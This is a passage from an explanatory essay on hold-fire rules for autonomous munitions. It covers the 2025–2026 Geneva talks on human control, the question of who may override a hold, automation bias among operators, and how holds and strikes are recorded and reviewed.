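Such rules could govern a hold as well as a launch. For the road, one rule might require an operator to approve any later strike if the hold involves a possible civilian and the link works. Another might make the munition abort its attack if the link does not work. A ship under missile attack might have a rule that lets the weapon fire unless the crew vetoes it.

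Someone must be able to establish during the flight whether the conditions hold, and the conditions can change partway through, for instance if the link fails after an operator has started to look. A strict default handles this fairly well, but without an international exception it would prevent the unsupervised munition over the road from flying at all. A state that finds this too strict could still use the if-then form with its own defaults, but it would lose the safeguard of needing other states to agree.

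### What states could agree on

States have been arguing in Geneva about much the same question, whether people must be able to act on their judgement after launch. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 said that states should make sure these weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" have mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. This is weaker than the ICRC's demand because the "or" means a state could choose a timer even where a working off switch was feasible. The wording was provisional, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists further versions from June, July and September.

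From 31 August, the group debated the June version together with changes the chair had suggested in August. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the amended text let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with the law. Ireland wanted to add that people must remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the weapon's operation.

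Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that the Irish wording did not require constant control. If the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. Norway also pointed out that a determination before activation is not always enough, because the duty of constant care requires people to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan added that a commander can act with great care and still have no means of stopping the weapon.

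Singapore's objection is right for missiles but has little force for the munition over the road. Holding fire gives minutes in which someone could look at the bus, so the obstacle is the communications link rather than human reaction time. A treaty could distinguish the two cases by how much time a hold provides.

States also disagreed about the list of practical measures, such as limits on area and duration. Israel called them examples of useful tools and wanted the words "where appropriate" included. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, but the ICRC considered them a minimum and said every weapon needed all of them, though the details would vary. Norway asked the chair to restore a limit on the number of engagements before someone has to reauthorise the weapon, which would force a pause even if the scene check detected no mismatch.

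The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch credits the report with affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but regrets that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

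By then, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, more than half of its 128 members. Austria argued for a treaty a few days later at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It warned that many different national approaches could undermine the law and that more discussion alone would settle nothing. At the same meeting, Russia said that existing law applies in full, that these weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States also prefers national guidelines, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

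Before the November review conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Any single country can block a decision under the CCW, as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, explains. The proposal failed, but the conference gave the experts two more years, during which they may recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol, A News adds.

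For now, national policy decides what a munition does after it holds fire. If two armies flew the same munition over the same bus and it lost its link, one army's policy could have it leave and the other's could have it carry on. No treaty on autonomous weapons establishes which is right, though the general duties on precautions would still apply to both armies.

### Who may override a hold

An operator who overrides a hold makes a new decision to attack. That person needs the authority to weigh civilian harm against military advantage and enough information to do it, which rules out a technician who only flies the munition. When the hold concerns people, it seems sensible to require someone at least as senior as the person who approved the launch. Someone more junior could review a hold triggered by a roadside billboard, if the picture clearly shows a billboard.

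Some holds call for extra caution. If figures beside the tank appear to be surrendering, the operator should need positive evidence that they are still fighting before allowing the attack, not just doubt about whether they mean to surrender.

The screen will influence the operator's answer. Showing "scene mismatch, 0.83" beside "tank, 97 per cent" encourages the operator to approve firing, because the more confident figure is for the tank's identity, which nobody disputes. A better screen would outline the bus, show the expected scene next to it, give the age of the picture and list what the sensor cannot detect, such as people inside vehicles. The weapon should keep holding fire unless the operator actively approves firing.

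In the bus case, the operator needs to know where the passengers are and how long the munition can wait. People may still be inside even if the door is open and the front seats are empty. The munition has 20 minutes of fuel to spare, so the operator has little reason to assume the bus is empty without checking further.

The December draft asks states to provide understandable interfaces and to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. After many unneeded holds, an operator may trust the munition too much when it reports a tank and too little when it reports a problem. A stricter check can make the operator less careful, because a larger share of its holds are unneeded. At the middle setting in the earlier example, 190 of 235 holds were unneeded. The chance that ten holds in a row are all unneeded is then (190/235)¹⁰, or about 12 per cent, so an operator could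 go a week without seeing a justified one. At the stricter setting, 475 of 524 holds were unneeded, and the chance rises to about 37 per cent.

To see the effect, suppose two operators each review all 235 holds at the middle setting. A careful operator approves 150 of the 190 lawful strikes and 3 of the 45 unlawful ones. A hurried operator approves 180 of the lawful strikes and 30 of the unlawful ones.

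| Arrangement | Unlawful strikes | Lawful strikes | Share of strikes that are unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene check, no override | 5 | 760 | 0.7% |
| Careful operator | 8 | 910 | 0.9% |
| Hurried operator | 35 | 940 | 3.6% |
| No scene check | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |

The careful operator recovers most of the lost attacks but adds three unlawful strikes. The hurried operator recovers only 30 more attacks than the careful one and adds 27 more unlawful strikes, which removes most of the benefit of the check.

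Most holds in this example are unneeded, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that operators are careless. Supervisors can test for carelessness by mixing in recorded scenes whose answer they know, in training or in exercises, and counting how many buses the operator approves firing on. They can also ask for a reason that names the object, such as "billboard, nobody near it", because giving one requires a closer look than clicking does. An operator who takes two seconds over each approval isn't comparing the two pictures. Where operators keep approving fire on the buses in these tests, the state should withdraw the power to override until it has fixed the problem.

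### Records and corrections

When a hold turns out to have been unnecessary, people will ask to change the rule, and some of those requests will be reasonable. To judge a request, a reviewer needs to know what the munition recorded before and after the hold, which condition stopped it, and which versions of the software, the rule and the expected scene it carried. If a person took part, the record should include the picture they saw, how old it was, what they decided and why, and how long the decision took. The same file should include any later evidence of who was actually on the road.

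The army has to keep records of strikes as well as holds. Holds are easy to study because the tank drives away and reviewers can take their time with the pictures. If the weapon misses a change in the scene and fires, the mistake may come to light only if investigators visit the road or talk to the families. A file of holds alone will therefore contain many reasons to loosen the rule and almost none to tighten it. Reviewers can correct for this by examining a random sample of strikes, including those that everyone thought were fine.

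Before anyone changes the rule, engineers should run the new version on every stored scene and list the holds it would have released. With an exception for "stationary vehicles on the verge", that list would include the stopped bus. An exception for "the burnt-out lorry at this spot, until the end of the month" would release far fewer holds.

Each version also needs to be compared with the rule that the reviewer first approved, not just with the previous version. If ten successive changes each permit strikes in 5 per cent more scenes, the final rule permits strikes in about 63 per cent more scenes than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though each change looks small. The people who request a change should not approve it, and an override in one attack should not change the rule. The December draft would have states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies,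 selects or engages targets, which clearly includes a new exception to a hold-fire rule.

States could not agree to require the records themselves. According to the United Nations transcript of the September debate, Pakistan argued that nobody can establish individual responsibility or investigate effectively after an attack unless the weapon is traceable and explainable. Russia found these terms unclear. It also wanted to delete a clause on national mechanisms for investigating incidents, which it called interference in internal affairs. The chair defended a shortened version of the clause, saying it no longer interfered in internal matters. The final report dropped traceability and explainability, along with predictability and reliability, according to Human Rights Watch.

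A state that wants such records will have to require them itself. Self-destruction makes this harder because it destroys the munition's stored data. The munition could send a short report first, but transmitting may reveal its position. If the link is jammed, the report will not arrive and the planners will learn only that the munition did not strike. Unless someone investigates why, they may record the flight as a malfunction, with no mention of the bus.
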